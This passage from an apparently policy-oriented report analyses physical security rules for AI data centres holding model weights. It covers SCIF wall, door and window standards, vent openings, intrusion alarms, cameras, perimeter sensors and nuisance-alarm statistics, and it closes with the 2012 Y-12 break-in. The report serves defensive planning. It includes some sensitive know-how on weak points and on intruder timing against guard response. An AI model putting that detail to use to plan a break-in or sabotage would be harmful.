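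An intruder cannot pick a lock that has no outside face, so they must force the door or have help from inside. The permanent alarm detects a helper opening the exit during working hours, when the room's motion sensors are off.

The section also requires emergency exits to meet the general rules for perimeter doors, which allow no glass panels in or beside the door. A steel door must be 1¾ inches thick with faces of 18-gauge steel (about 1.2 mm). The metal must be thicker where an intruder is likely to attack, at 10-gauge (about 3.4 mm) around the lock and 7-gauge (about 4.6 mm) at the hinges. Hinge pins on the outside must be non-removable, because an intruder can free a door by knocking out ordinary pins, without touching the lock.

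A solid wooden door of the same thickness is also acceptable, which suggests that these rules alone do not guarantee much resistance to a crowbar, although they do prevent the quickest and quietest ways in.

BIS did not cite section 3-4.6.7, which covers the main entrance. In a SCIF, this door needs an electronic access device, an approved deadbolt and a high-security combination lock. Read literally, clause (f) specified the lock on the fire exit but not on the main entrance. The NIST controls elsewhere in paragraph 14 partly filled this gap by requiring access control and guards at entrances, but they did not specify how strong the door must be.

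Racks are tall and heavy, so they are easier to bring in through a wide opening. The manual advises against double doors on the perimeter. Where they are used, it requires an alarm switch on each leaf, deadbolts at the top and bottom of one leaf, and a strip over the gap between the leaves. It allows roll-up doors only where nobody discusses secrets, which does not rule out a server hall, and requires 18-gauge steel with a deadbolt on each side. A loading door like this is probably the easiest part of the hall to break through. Placing it inside another locked room would force an intruder to get through two barriers.

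### Reasons for banning windows

BIS banned windows from "server core areas", a stricter rule than the SCIF manual's. Under the manual, designers need only make every effort to minimise windows, especially on the ground floor. Any window they include must be impossible to open and must protect the room from being seen or overheard. If its lower edge is less than 18 feet above the ground, it must also meet the standard for the rest of the perimeter and have an alarm.

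The 18 feet are measured from any platform an intruder could stand on, including a lower roof or mechanical equipment. Data centres have a lot of such equipment against their outer walls, so a window 25 feet above the ground may still need the extra protection if a chiller is below it.

The ban on windows has precedents. According to an older Department of Defense design guide, SCIF rules did not absolutely forbid windows, but the people who used the rooms typically wanted none. A military handbook from the same department called for secure areas to be built with four inches of reinforced concrete or eight inches of solid masonry, "without windows".

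The best reason for banning windows is to prevent forced entry. Ordinary glass breaks in seconds, and an intruder who climbs through a window avoids the door's locks and hinges. Strong glazing would help, but an inspector would then have to check the glass, frame and fixings, which is unnecessary if there is no window. Replacing a window with concrete adds a serious obstacle, but replacing it with gypsum board adds much less protection.

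Observation is a weaker reason against windows, because frosted glass would solve most of the problem. The manual accepts acid-etched or sandblasted glass, which lets in light but obscures the view. Through clear glass, someone outside could count racks, identify the hardware and learn where the cameras and guards are. This would help them plan a raid, but it would not reveal the model weights.

Eavesdropping matters even less here. Glass carries vibrations from speech, so the manual suggests fitting noise generators to large panes. This is a real concern in a SCIF full of analysts, but it gives almost no support for banning windows in a server hall with no confidential conversations. Glass can also let radio signals out, but so can an unshielded gypsum wall, so a ban does little to contain those signals unless the operator shields the rest of the room.

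Explosions are a better reason to avoid windows. A blast can turn a window into fast-moving fragments, which is why military standards for occupied buildings address glazing. Few people work in a server hall, but fragments could damage the racks and cut their coolant hoses. A windowless outer wall removes the glass, though a light wall may break up and throw debris. Putting the hall in the middle of the building, as the manual advises for the most secure area of a large facility, protects better against both glass and debris.

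The strongest argument for the ban on windows may be that operators would lose little. Accelerators don't need daylight, and sunlight adds heat that the operator has to remove. The main loss would be the internal viewing panels through which some operators show visitors their machines. BIS did not limit the ban to outside windows, so it would probably have covered these panels too. Offices and break rooms outside the server core area could keep their windows.

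### How long the room holds out

Walls and doors help guards only if they delay an intruder long enough, and the SCIF documents give very little information about how long that delay would be. The one useful figure is in the IC Tech Spec's rules for sites abroad, which refer builders to Wall B or Wall C when a room must provide "five minutes of forced-entry protection". The rules give no figure for Wall A.

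The five-minute figure is hard to rely on because it comes without a list of tools or a number of attackers. Someone with a hammer and a hand saw might well need five minutes to get through gypsum board and steel mesh, but half-inch plywood would probably not last that long against a cordless circular saw.

An intruder will choose the easiest way in, so a strong door in a weak wall gives only as much delay as the wall. In the earlier example, a saboteur who has just opened the outer door needs three minutes to get through the hardened inner door and three more to smash the rack. Guards five minutes away arrive with a minute to spare. Suppose the wall beside the inner door is Wall A and the saboteur can break through it in one minute, which is a guess, but not an extreme one for gypsum board. The attack then takes four minutes, and the guards arrive a minute late. Wall B or C nominally takes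 five minutes to break through, so the door is again the quicker route and the guards arrive in time.

The US Department of Defense covers forced entry in a separate manual, *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2020), which replaced an older handbook on the physical security of buildings. BIS cited the SCIF manual but not this one, although a site with guards 15 minutes away most needs to delay forced entry.

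Attack testing measures resistance to break-ins more directly. Under LPS 1175, a standard of the British-based Loss Prevention Certification Board, testers try to break through a complete product, such as a door with its frame and lock, using a specified set of tools. The current ratings combine a letter for the tools, from A for the lightest set to H for the heaviest, with a number of minutes. A door rated C5 has withstood the C tools for at least five minutes. Products with the same number can differ greatly in strength, because it is much easier to withstand small hand tools for five minutes than power tools.

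For a server hall, such a rating is more useful than a specified steel thickness because a designer can match the door and wall panels to the time the guards need to respond and the tools a likely intruder would carry. The rating holds only if the door and panels are installed correctly, and an attacker with better tools than the testers used will get through sooner.

EN 50600-2-5, the European standard on data centre security, and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 22237-6, divide a site into areas with protection classes from 1 to 4. For access, Class 1 areas are public or semi-public, and Class 2 areas are open to all authorised staff and visitors. Class 3 areas are restricted to specified people, and Class 4 areas to specified people with an identified need to be there. A server hall would normally be Class 3 or 4.

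These classes help an operator arrange the building so that people pass through less secure areas to reach more secure ones. The SCIF manual recommends the same kind of zoning. But an access class describes who may enter a room and does not by itself establish how many minutes the wall will withstand an attack. An operator could use the protection classes for the layout, attack-tested products to delay intruders, and the SCIF rules on full-height walls and paint to help detect secret entry.

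### Openings for cooling and power

Every pipe, cable and duct that serves the hall needs a hole in its wall. The SCIF rules require bars, a grille or a mesh across any vent or duct opening larger than 96 square inches, which is about 10 inches square. Openings less than six inches in one dimension are exempt because they are too narrow for a person. Bars must be at least half an inch thick and welded into a grid, spaced about six inches apart. An access hatch in the duct lets inspectors check that nobody has cut the bars.

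The manual is written for rooms with much less equipment than an AI server hall. It sets a minimum size of 10 feet by 8 feet for telecommunications rooms, and warns that computers can produce up to five times as much heat per unit of area as an office.

The openings a server hall needs depend mainly on whether water or air carries away the heat. A hall with 100 racks that draw 140 kilowatts each uses 14 megawatts in total, nearly all of which becomes heat. If water carries away all of that heat and warms by 10°C, the hall needs about 330 litres per second. At two metres per second, that much water fits through one pipe about 18 inches across, with another for the return.

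Air needs far more space. If only a tenth of the heat leaves in air that warms by 12°C, the hall needs nearly 100 cubic metres of air per second. At an air speed of five metres per second, the supply ducts need a total opening of about 19 square metres, roughly 300 times the SCIF threshold, and the return ducts need the same again.

Bars can secure even these openings. Half-inch bars at six-inch spacing block about 16% of the area, so the designer can restore the airflow by making the openings about a fifth larger or using stronger fans. Acoustic treatment is a bigger problem. A SCIF duct also needs sound baffles or a Z-shaped section, and according to the manual, baffles can create enough back pressure to affect the whole ventilation design. A server hall doesn't need acoustic treatment, and leaving it out removes much of the conflict between security and cooling.

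Another solution is to keep the air inside the secure boundary. Cooling units in the hall can recirculate the air and transfer its heat to water, so that mainly pipes cross the wall. But maintenance workers then have to enter the hall to service the units, which goes against the manual's advice to keep building services outside secure areas. A reasonable compromise is to put the units in a locked corridor along the side of the hall, connected to it by barred openings, so that technicians can service them without going near the racks.

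Large pipes are a less serious break-in risk than ducts, because an intruder would have to drain and cut an 18-inch water pipe before crawling through it. The manual's rule on bars does not mention pipes, but builders still have to seal the gap around each one. Pipes are more attractive to a saboteur, who can stop the cooling by closing a valve outside the hall, so pumps and valves need their own locked rooms.

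The manual gives conflicting guidance on power and network cables. It recommends that utilities enter a secure room at a single point, to limit holes, but requires two entry points on separate routes for critical operations that need redundant supplies. A single entry point gives a spy fewer openings to exploit but lets a saboteur cut all the supplies at once. For an AI data centre, two small, well-sealed entry points on opposite sides are probably better, because a cable opening can be made too narrow for a person, while losing all power would shut down the hall.

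## Alarms inside the building

Walls and doors slow intruders down, while the intrusion detection system (IDS) detects them inside the building. Section 3-4.17.3, the third part of the SCIF manual that BIS cited, covers the IDS. It is much more detailed than the wall paragraph, with eight sub-paragraphs on matters such as sensors, cables, the control unit and backup power.

### From the door to the monitoring station

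An ordinary door alarm has a switch on the frame and a magnet on the door. When the door opens, the magnet moves away and the switch trips. A burglar can defeat it by holding another magnet near the switch while the door opens. A balanced magnetic switch triggers the alarm whenever the magnetic field is too weak or too strong, so an extra magnet sets it off too.

The Department of Defense requires door switches on perimeter doors and on any other opening a person could fit through, such as a roof hatch. The switches must meet level 2 of UL 634, a product standard from the American testing organisation UL. Only balanced magnetic switches that pass additional performance tests get this rating. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also requires a test of each switch after installation. The alarm must go off before the door opens further than its own thickness, which is 1¾ inches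 for a standard SCIF door.

Motion sensors cover the space behind the doors, the places where assets are stored, and the routes to those places, but they do not have to cover the whole room. In a server hall, tall racks block a sensor's view into the next aisle, so good positions include the entrances and the cross-aisles at the ends of the rows.

The sensors must be listed under UL 639, which tests whether a detector works reliably as a product. The listing doesn't cover installation mistakes, such as pointing a detector at the back of a rack, so the IC Tech Spec adds a walking test in the finished room. The tester takes four steps at one step per second, covering about ten feet, then pauses and repeats the trial throughout the room and from different directions. The sensors must raise an alarm in at least three out of every four consecutive trials.

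A system that barely passes could miss a quarter of these ten-foot walks. If the misses were independent, an intruder would have a 1 in 16 chance of walking 20 feet undetected, but they are unlikely to be, because a blind spot behind a rack is there every time. The test also does not cover an intruder who crawls or moves very slowly.

Some sensors combine two technologies, such as infrared and microwave. Manufacturers often set them to raise an alarm only when both react, which reduces false alarms. In a SCIF, either technology must be able to raise the alarm alone. If each technology detects 90% of intruders and causes one false alarm every 60 days, and the two work independently, a sensor that needs both to react would detect 81% of intruders, with hardly any false alarms. A sensor that either can trigger would detect 99%, but with a false alarm every 30 days.

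The sensors report to a control unit inside the protected room, where only cleared staff can arm or disarm the system. The cables between them must serve only the alarm system and should stay inside the room. The control unit also raises an alarm if a sensor fails or someone opens an equipment cover.

The alarm on the main entrance can have a delay of up to 30 seconds so that staff have time to disarm the system, but an intruder who forces that door gets the same 30 seconds. In the earlier example, where guards five minutes away had a one-minute margin, a 30-second delay on the outer door would halve that margin.

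The alarm travels from the control unit to the monitoring station over a line with government-certified encryption, which makes it much harder for an intruder to replace the real signal with a forged all-clear. An intruder can still cut the line, so the station also has to treat a lost signal as a problem. If a fault stops the system from monitoring the room, cleared staff must occupy the room, or guards must watch its outside, until the system works again.

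The system also needs 24 hours of standby power, from batteries, generators or both. A site that relies on a generator must still have at least four hours of battery power for the alarm, in case the generator is slow to start. The switch to backup power must not set off an intrusion alarm, but the control unit and the monitoring station must both show that it has happened, because a saboteur may begin by cutting the power.

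Standby power for the alarms is one of the cheapest parts of the standard for an AI site to meet. An alarm system drawing an assumed 50 watts would use 1.2 kilowatt-hours in a day, enough to run a single 140-kilowatt rack for about 31 seconds.

### Intruders who come through the wall

Door switches do not detect someone cutting through a wall, and motion sensors inside the hall react only once the intruder is in the room. Delay counts only after detection, so the time the intruder spends cutting through the wall does not give guards more time to respond.

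Suppose a saboteur takes five minutes to cut through Wall B and three more to smash a rack, and the guards are five minutes away. If the first alarm comes from a motion sensor in the hall, the guards arrive two minutes too late. A motion sensor in the corridor outside would raise the alarm before the cutting started, so the guards would arrive with three minutes to spare.

SCIF rules partly allow for this. The Department of Defense requires an IDS in all interior areas that give reasonable access to the asset, which could include such a corridor. But the IC Tech Spec normally requires sensors to be inside the secure room, and the accrediting official must approve any outside it. For a server hall, the corridor is probably one of the best places for a sensor, especially if few people have a reason to be there.

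The same reasoning applies to the space under a raised floor. SCIF rules do not normally require motion sensors there or above a false ceiling, although an accrediting official can demand them at high-threat sites abroad. If the walls run from slab to slab, an intruder would have to break through a wall or slab to enter this space from outside. But a technician with legitimate access could hide there, or use it to move between cages without passing the sensors in the aisles.

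### The limit on false alarms

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows no more than one false alarm every 30 days in each partition, a part of the system that staff can arm and disarm separately. It counts an alarm as false if a change in the environment, faulty equipment or an electrical disturbance caused it and no intrusion was confirmed. If a system exceeds the limit, someone must do a technical evaluation to find the cause, fix it and record the result.

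This is a strict limit for a large room. In a partition with 50 sensors, each could cause a false alarm only once every 1,500 days (about four years) on average. Infrared sensors react to changes in heat, and a rack's exhaust can change temperature quickly when a training job starts or stops, so a sensor facing the racks might exceed the limit by itself.

An operator could make compliance easier by creating more partitions. A campus with 40 halls would be allowed one false alarm a month as a single partition, but 40 a month if each hall had its own. Separate partitions are legitimate and make faults easier to trace, but the monitoring station could then receive more than one false alarm a day. For the staff who respond, the site total matters more than the number in each partition.

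The limit has to be strict because SCIF guards must treat every alarm as an unauthorised entry until someone resolves it. A cleared person must inspect the room, try to find the cause and reset the system, which must not reset itself. This procedure is practical once a month but not ten times a night, which is how often outdoor sensors can go off in bad weather.

BIS did not cite the limit directly. It appears only in the IC Tech Spec, and the manual adopts that document's alarm rules as a whole in section 3-4.17, one level above the section BIS named. An operator who followed only the cited text could have installed all the right sensors and then ignored their alarms because they were too frequent.

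### A hall that is rarely empty

The cited section requires an IDS to protect a space "when not occupied". This makes sense for an office of intelligence analysts, who would notice a stranger during the day. The last person to leave arms the system.

A large server hall may have someone in it at any hour, but usually only a few people. A technician replacing a cable at three in the morning cannot see past the next row of racks. If the operator disarms the whole hall while the technician works, the motion sensors will not detect an intruder at the other end. The emergency exit and tamper alarms stay armed, but an intruder who got in another way will not set them off.

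The National Counterintelligence and Security Center already requires control units that can keep some sensors armed while others are off. An operator could make each group of rows a partition and disarm only the one where a technician has a scheduled job. The loading doors and roof hatches could stay armed except during deliveries and maintenance. The main drawback is the staff time taken up by alarms when technicians enter the wrong row. These alarms might not count towards the monthly limit on false alarms, because the definition of a false alarm does not mention human error, but guards would still have to deal with them.

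When the motion sensors are off, the hall depends more on the controls at its entrance. If nobody is watching a SCIF's entrance, an automated system must check any two of a badge, a PIN and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. It may admit no more than 1 in 10,000 unauthorised people and turn away no more than 1 in 1,000 authorised ones. At that limit, staff making 200 entries a day could expect a wrongful refusal about every five days, which is tolerable. These error rates do not cover an intruder who follows an employee through an open door.

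Motion sensors and door switches also don't help much in an armed robbery during working hours. At Unigen, employees were already in the building, so any motion sensors would probably have been off. A hidden duress button would have been more useful. Section 3-4.16 of the manual, which BIS did not cite, requires duress alarms to alert the monitoring station without any sound or light in the room.

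### A standard that foreign operators may be unable to read

The alarm's installation, its components and the monitoring station must comply with UL 2050, the standard for alarm systems that protect classified material. The installation must meet Extent 3, one of UL's grades for how much of a site an alarm system covers. The manual does not include the requirements for Extent 3, so an operator has to consult UL 2050 for them.

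According to the Department of Defense, UL distributes UL 2050 material only to those who can show relevant involvement in national industrial security, which in practice means work connected with US classified contracts. An American cloud company that runs classified systems for the government would probably qualify, but a data centre operator in Malaysia probably would not, even though its chip licence exemption would have depended on complying with the standard.

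That operator could still have achieved most of the standard's aims. It could have bought switches and sensors with the right UL ratings and followed UL 681, the general standard for installing burglar alarms, which UL 2050 incorporates. It could also have run the door and walking tests, since the IC Tech Spec is public. But it could not have confirmed that the result met Extent 3.

The staffing rules would have been harder to meet. Outside the United States, the people who install and test a SCIF alarm need a US Top Secret clearance, or a Secret clearance and an escort. Staff at the monitoring station must be eligible for a Secret clearance. Most foreign data centres could not hire such people locally. These rules are in the IC Tech Spec rather than the cited section, so BIS may not have meant to include them.

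The cited section also requires, in its last sub-paragraph (3-4.17.3.8), that the accrediting official approve the plans before anyone installs the system. No commercial operator could have met this requirement as written, because commercial sites had no accrediting official. BIS could have solved both problems by naming the tests a system had to pass and allowing the annual assessor to witness them.

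### Cameras in the server hall

Commercial data centres routinely have cameras at their doors and along their aisles. The Department of Defense bans cameras inside a SCIF and any outside camera with a view inside (section 3-4.17.2), but it allows one at the main entrance so that staff inside can see who is at the door. The IC Tech Spec is less strict and lets an accrediting official approve video monitoring with suitable countermeasures.

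The ban protects classified papers and screens, which a camera could record for anyone who gained access to its feed. A server hall has few of either, and a picture of the aisle would reveal little more than the view through a window. A camera with a view of a keypad or a technician's laptop poses some risk, but the operator can point it elsewhere and keep the video on a separate network.

BIS cited the section on alarms but not the one banning cameras, so operators could keep their cameras. Leaving out the ban was probably right, whether or not it was deliberate. Without a camera, someone has to go to the room to find out whether an alarm is real. Suppose the guards are five minutes away with a minute to spare, but wait while a colleague takes two minutes to walk to the hall and look inside. They would arrive a minute late. With a camera, the monitoring station could check within seconds.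 SCIF guards avoid this wait by responding to every alarm as if it were real, which again depends on having very few false alarms.

Cameras also help against tampering by employees who are allowed in the hall, a threat the rest of the IDS barely addresses. Door switches and motion sensors cannot distinguish a technician replacing a faulty tray from one attaching a device to it. A recording might show the difference if the camera has a clear view of the work and someone reviews the footage. It would be most useful when the operator already knows which rack to check and roughly when the tampering happened.

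### Which version of the SCIF rules is in force

The Department of Defense based its 2023 manual on version 1.5.1 of the IC Tech Spec. That version was apparently still in force in mid-2026, despite the reported overhaul of 2025.

According to Stolley and colleagues, the overhaul also brought stricter technology requirements for access control and video, and contractors had until the end of 2025 to plan how they would comply. Cushman & Wakefield, a property firm, reports in *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the planning requirement on 4 May 2026. It says that version 1.5.1 "remains the governing baseline" and that a revised version is on the way. This account is probably the better guide because it is more recent and more specific about the version. The withdrawal also casts doubt on the 2028 compliance deadline, which Fisher (2026),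 in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, still presented as current in July.

The revision may have been issued since. In March, an industry representative said that ICS 705-01, the standard above the IC Tech Spec, was expected in "Q1", according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). It was therefore due within two weeks if "Q1" referred to the calendar year, or between October and December 2026 if it referred to the next federal fiscal year.

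A newer IC Tech Spec overrides the manual. While the export rule was in the code, the intelligence community could therefore have changed what a commercial data centre abroad had to install without BIS amending the rule or consulting the operators.

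## Sensors at the site perimeter

Door switches and motion sensors detect an intruder only at or inside the building. Sensors at the fence can raise the alarm several minutes earlier. The 2025 export rule let operators install them instead of running patrols. BIS required a perimeter intrusion detection system (PIDS) but did not specify the type, how reliably it had to detect people, or how many nuisance alarms it could cause, so a fence cable that triggered whenever the wind blew would have complied on paper.

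Few buildings need perimeter sensors. The US Department of Defense (DoD) lists nuclear and chemical weapons stores, parking areas for high-value aircraft, and missile defence sites among the places that must have them. Some of the most detailed public guidance comes from DoD and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear sites in the United States. Much of this guidance assumes a wide strip of cleared land along the fence, which a data centre on an expensive plot may not have.

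### How each type works

Most sites already have a fence, so it is usually the cheapest place for a sensor. Installers attach a cable or a row of small vibration detectors to the mesh, and a processor raises an alarm when the shaking passes a set level. Most processors require several disturbances within a short time, so a single knock doesn't raise an alarm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises against making a fence sensor a site's only line of detection.

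A fibre-optic fence cable carries light through a glass fibre. Shaking or bending the fibre changes the pattern of light that reaches the far end, and a processor checks for changes typical of climbing and cutting. Electrical interference does not affect the fibre, whereas most other fence sensors are unsuitable near high-voltage lines. An AI campus has its own substations, so fibre is probably the natural choice there.

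Buried cable creates a radio field above the ground. Installers lay two cables side by side, typically five feet apart and nine inches deep, and gaps in the shielding let energy leak from one to the other. A person who walks through the field changes the signal in the second cable. The system is invisible and follows uneven ground, but wet clay absorbs the signal. Where the soil freezes, the operator has to recalibrate with the seasons. Buried pipes and power cables, which are common on data centre campuses, can also distort the field.

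A microwave sensor has a transmitter and a receiver that face each other along the perimeter, usually up to about 400 feet apart. Someone moving between them disturbs the signal. Infrared sensors use a stack of narrow beams between two towers and raise an alarm when something blocks one or more. The beams take up very little width, so they suit sites where the fence runs close to a road or a building.

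Ground surveillance radar detects moving objects across five to a few hundred acres and tracks several at once. Operators normally point it outwards to get a warning before anyone reaches the fence. DoD recommends it only as a supplement to ordinary perimeter sensors, partly because it covers land where people and animals may legitimately be.

Thermal cameras form a picture from heat and need no light. According to DoD, an uncooled model has a range of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 yards. Video analytics software, which searches the picture for people or vehicles, can raise an alarm or follow the target.

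The table combines guidance from DoD and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, except for the nuisance sources of thermal cameras, which are a reasonable guess.

| Sensor | Common nuisance alarms | What the site must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Cable on the fence | Wind above about 20 mph, hail, animals, rattling signs | A tight, well-built fence |
| Buried cable | Running or rippling water, nearby vehicles, larger animals | A drained strip 30 feet wide, suitable soil |
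| Microwave | The first seconds of hard rain, puddles, rabbits, a moving fence | A flat, clear strip 30 feet wide |
| Infrared beams | Fog, heavy snow, flocks of birds, low sun | Level ground and a clear line between towers |
| Ground radar | Ordinary movement outside the fence | Open, level land |
| Thermal camera with analytics | Animals, vehicles, perhaps warm exhaust air | A clear view and trained operators |

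Construction is likely to be a particular problem for perimeter sensors at AI sites, which often expand while the first halls are running. Trucks and crews near the boundary can set off almost any of them. An operator may have to switch off the sensors in the affected zones during the day and post a guard there instead.

In the July 2025 edition of its manual, DoD decided against treating video analytics as a primary sensor. It judged that traditional sensors are generally better at detecting intruders, cause fewer nuisance alarms, connect more easily to alarm systems and cost less. It would consider analytics as the intrusion sensor where unusual conditions cast doubt on all the other sensors. Analytics is still the most tempting option for a data centre, because the site already has cameras. DoD's judgement is general and the technology changes quickly, so an operator with a recent product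 has good reason to test it against a fence cable on its own site.

### Measuring detection

Probability of detection is the chance that a sensor raises an alarm when someone crosses the area it covers. DoD requires at least 95% and aims for 99%. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) sets a goal of 90% with 95% confidence. The sensor should detect anyone who weighs 35 kilograms or more, whether they walk, run, crawl, jump or roll.

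The confidence level describes the strength of the test evidence. Testers can only estimate a sensor's probability of detection by sending people across the zone and counting the alarms, and a mediocre sensor may pass a short test by chance. The draft guide therefore calls for 30 crossings, all of which must raise an alarm. A sensor that detects 90% of intruders would pass this test only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042), so a tester who sees 30 alarms out of 30 can be at least 95% confident that the sensor detects more than 90% of intruders.

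A sensor needs a detection rate far above 90% to reliably pass a test of 30 crossings without a miss. One that detects 95% of intruders, DoD's minimum, would pass only about one time in five, while one that detects 99% would pass about three times in four. To show with 95% confidence that a sensor meets DoD's minimum, testers would need it to detect 59 crossings in a row.

The draft is more lenient after a miss. If engineers find no fault, the testers can make ten more crossings and pass the sensor with 39 alarms out of 40. The guide also gives a pass mark of 48 out of 50. These extra chances weaken the evidence, because a sensor with a true detection rate of 90% has about a 9% chance of passing by the fortieth crossing. The confidence is therefore about 91% rather than 95%.

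Testers should repeat the exercise in each zone, at the spot where detection is hardest, at least every six months and after every repair. The guide suggests doing this in bad weather. A site with 30 zones would need at least 1,800 crossings a year. A site can avoid much of this work by making one difficult crossing of each zone every week and adding up the results over the year.

The British authorities test products rather than installed systems, so their results don't cover whether an installer stretched the fence properly. NPSA's *Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems Evaluation Schemes* describes trials of 250 to 254 days for most types, long enough to include several seasons, in which laboratories measure both detection and false alarms. A product that passes receives one of three classes, based on how capable an attacker it can detect. NPSA shares the classes only with government and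 critical infrastructure sites, so a private operator abroad probably could not use them to choose a sensor.

Making a fence cable more sensitive raises its detection rate but also causes more nuisance alarms from gusts of wind. Detection rates are therefore useful only alongside the nuisance alarm rate, the number of such alarms in a given period. DoD allows an outdoor perimeter sensor an average of three nuisance alarms a day, plus one false alarm a day, which it defines as an alarm for which nobody can find a cause. Indoors, it allows three nuisance alarms a month.

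The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is stricter, at one nuisance alarm and one false alarm per zone per day. The same goal appeared in its 1997 guide, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems*. Staff called that guide technically out of date in the *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, but the 2023 draft revision left the alarm goal unchanged.

### One real alarm in 120,000

An AI campus with a three-kilometre perimeter would have 30 zones at DoD's standard length of about 100 metres each. Even one nuisance alarm per zone per day would add up to 10,950 a year.

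If one intruder crosses the perimeter in that decade and the sensors have a 90% chance of detecting them, the decade will contain an average of 0.9 real alarms and 109,500 nuisance alarms. Only about one alarm in 120,000 would then be real.

One intrusion a decade is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on it much. With one intrusion a year, about one alarm in 12,000 would be real, which is still far too few for an operator to expect a real alarm on any given night.

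Better detection barely changes the odds that an alarm is real. If the sensors caught 99% of intruders instead of 90%, one alarm in 111,000 would be real. Cutting nuisance alarms to a tenth would raise that to about one in 12,000. If each zone had one sensor and each sensor produced the most alarms DoD allows, three nuisance alarms and one false alarm per day, only about one in 490,000 would be real. Once a sensor detects most intruders, an operator who wants staff to take alarms seriously should spend money on drainage, animal fencing and a tighter fence before buying a more sensitive sensor.

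The control room receives an alarm every 48 minutes on average, day and night. An operator who works 220 eight-hour shifts a year handles about 2,200 alarms a year, or 66,000 over a 30-year career, and would more likely than not retire without seeing a real one. Dismissing every alarm without looking at the screen would be correct more than 99.999% of the time.

Storms make this worse because they cause many nuisance alarms at once. The fence cable might produce a hundred on a windy night, so the operator has the least time to check each one when the weather makes the camera images hardest to read.

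Unannounced tests are an easy way to change what operators expect. If a tester crossed the perimeter once a week, roughly one alarm in 210 would show a person at the fence. Under the nuclear guide, testers should warn the alarm station before routine weekly tests, which is sensible where guards are armed but does little to keep the operator alert. A site could instead warn a supervisor but not the operator, who would then have to spot the tester on the screen.

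### Requiring two sensors to agree

Putting two sensors in each zone and raising an alarm only when both react also reduces nuisance alarms. Like the dual-technology sensors indoors, this setup misses more intruders. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), an older edition of the manual, recommends this setup where nuisance alarms are a concern, but describes letting either sensor raise the alarm as more secure.

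The table applies the same calculation to the 30-zone campus. The detection rate of 95% per sensor comes from a Department of Defense example. The calculation assumes that the sensors work independently and that each causes one nuisance alarm per day. The two sensors count as agreeing if they react within a minute of each other.

| Arrangement in each zone | Intrusions missed | Nuisance alarms a year |
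|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 10,950 |
| Two sensors, either can raise the alarm | 0.25% | 21,900 |
| Two sensors, both must react | 9.75% | About 15 |

On these figures, requiring the sensors to agree removes almost all the nuisance alarms but nearly doubles the number of missed intrusions, so the system no longer meets DoD's 95% minimum. It would meet that minimum only if each sensor detected about 97.5% of intruders by itself.

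Requiring both sensors to trigger removes fewer nuisance alarms than it would if the sensors triggered independently, because nuisance alarms often have a shared cause, such as a storm that shakes the fence and fills the puddles in front of the microwave sensor. If only one nuisance alarm in ten sets off both sensors, about 1,100 a year remain. Shared causes also reduce the benefit of letting either sensor raise the alarm, since conditions that make one sensor miss an intruder may affect the other.

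The 2023 nuclear guide therefore advises combining sensors that use different detection methods. The sensors should also differ in what causes their nuisance alarms. Microwave sensors and buried cable work differently, but standing water disturbs both. A fence cable and infrared beams are a better pair in this respect, because the cable is disturbed mainly by wind and the beams mainly by fog, and wind and fog rarely occur together.

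The right choice depends on whether a missed alarm or a nuisance alarm would do more harm. A missed alarm at the fence matters more with a saboteur than with a thief, whom guards could still catch after a later alarm. Operators who fear sabotage should let either sensor raise the alarm, accept about 60 nuisance alarms a day and find a quick way to check them.

### Checking alarms by camera

Sites usually use cameras to check alarms quickly. Like Aragon, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an alarm as a detection only once someone has assessed it. If a sensor picks up 90% of intruders and the operator recognises 80% of those as real, the site detects 72%. Raising either rate by a given proportion raises the site's detection rate by the same proportion.

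When a sensor reacts, the system should immediately show the operator the camera that covers that zone and recorded pictures from just before and after the alarm, because an intruder may have left the camera's view by the time anyone looks. DoD considers a delay of 3 to 10 seconds between the sensor and the operator's screen acceptable. It recommends zones of about 100 metres partly because one fixed camera, with the right lens and position, can cover the whole length.

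Cameras save a lot of work. An operator who needs ten seconds to look at the pictures can check 30 alarms a day in five minutes. Driving to the fence and back for each alarm, at ten minutes a trip, would take a guard five hours. Guards would also be tempted to skip trips, particularly on nights when deer had already set off several alarms.

They also save time when an alarm is real, as they do in the server hall. In the earlier example, guards five minutes away had three and a half minutes to spare. If the control room sends someone to look at the fence before alerting those guards, the trip could easily use up that time.

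Cameras need light and clear air. American rules for sites with the most sensitive nuclear material require at least 0.2 foot-candles at ground level, about 2 lux, which is much dimmer than ordinary street lighting. Fog can set off infrared beams and also prevent an ordinary camera from showing what caused the alarm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises designers to shorten infrared zones from 100 metres to 80 or less where visibility is often poor, which it says also helps the cameras.

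Analytics software is probably more useful for filtering alarms than for replacing the fence sensor. If it correctly set aside 90% of nuisance alarms and wrongly set aside 1% of real ones, the operator on the 30-zone campus would see three alarms a day instead of 30, and about one in 12,000 would be real. A safer design would move pictures that seem to show a person to the top of the queue and keep the others below them, so that a mistake would delay the operator in seeing an intruder but not hide the intruder altogether.

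### The break-in at Y-12

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists (Liang, *Security Snafu*, 2012) broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the US government processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. They cut through three fences, reached the building that holds the highly enriched uranium, defaced it and beat on its wall with a hammer. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country.

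During the security breach at Y-12, the perimeter sensors worked, but nearly everything that should have happened after the alarms went wrong. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the guard force knew immediately that several alarms had gone off around the building.

A fixed camera covering the spot where the intruders entered had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature, which the Inspector General does not name, would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone, but it was also broken. Nobody could say for how long, because routine tests checked only whether the equipment was sending a signal, not whether all its functions worked.

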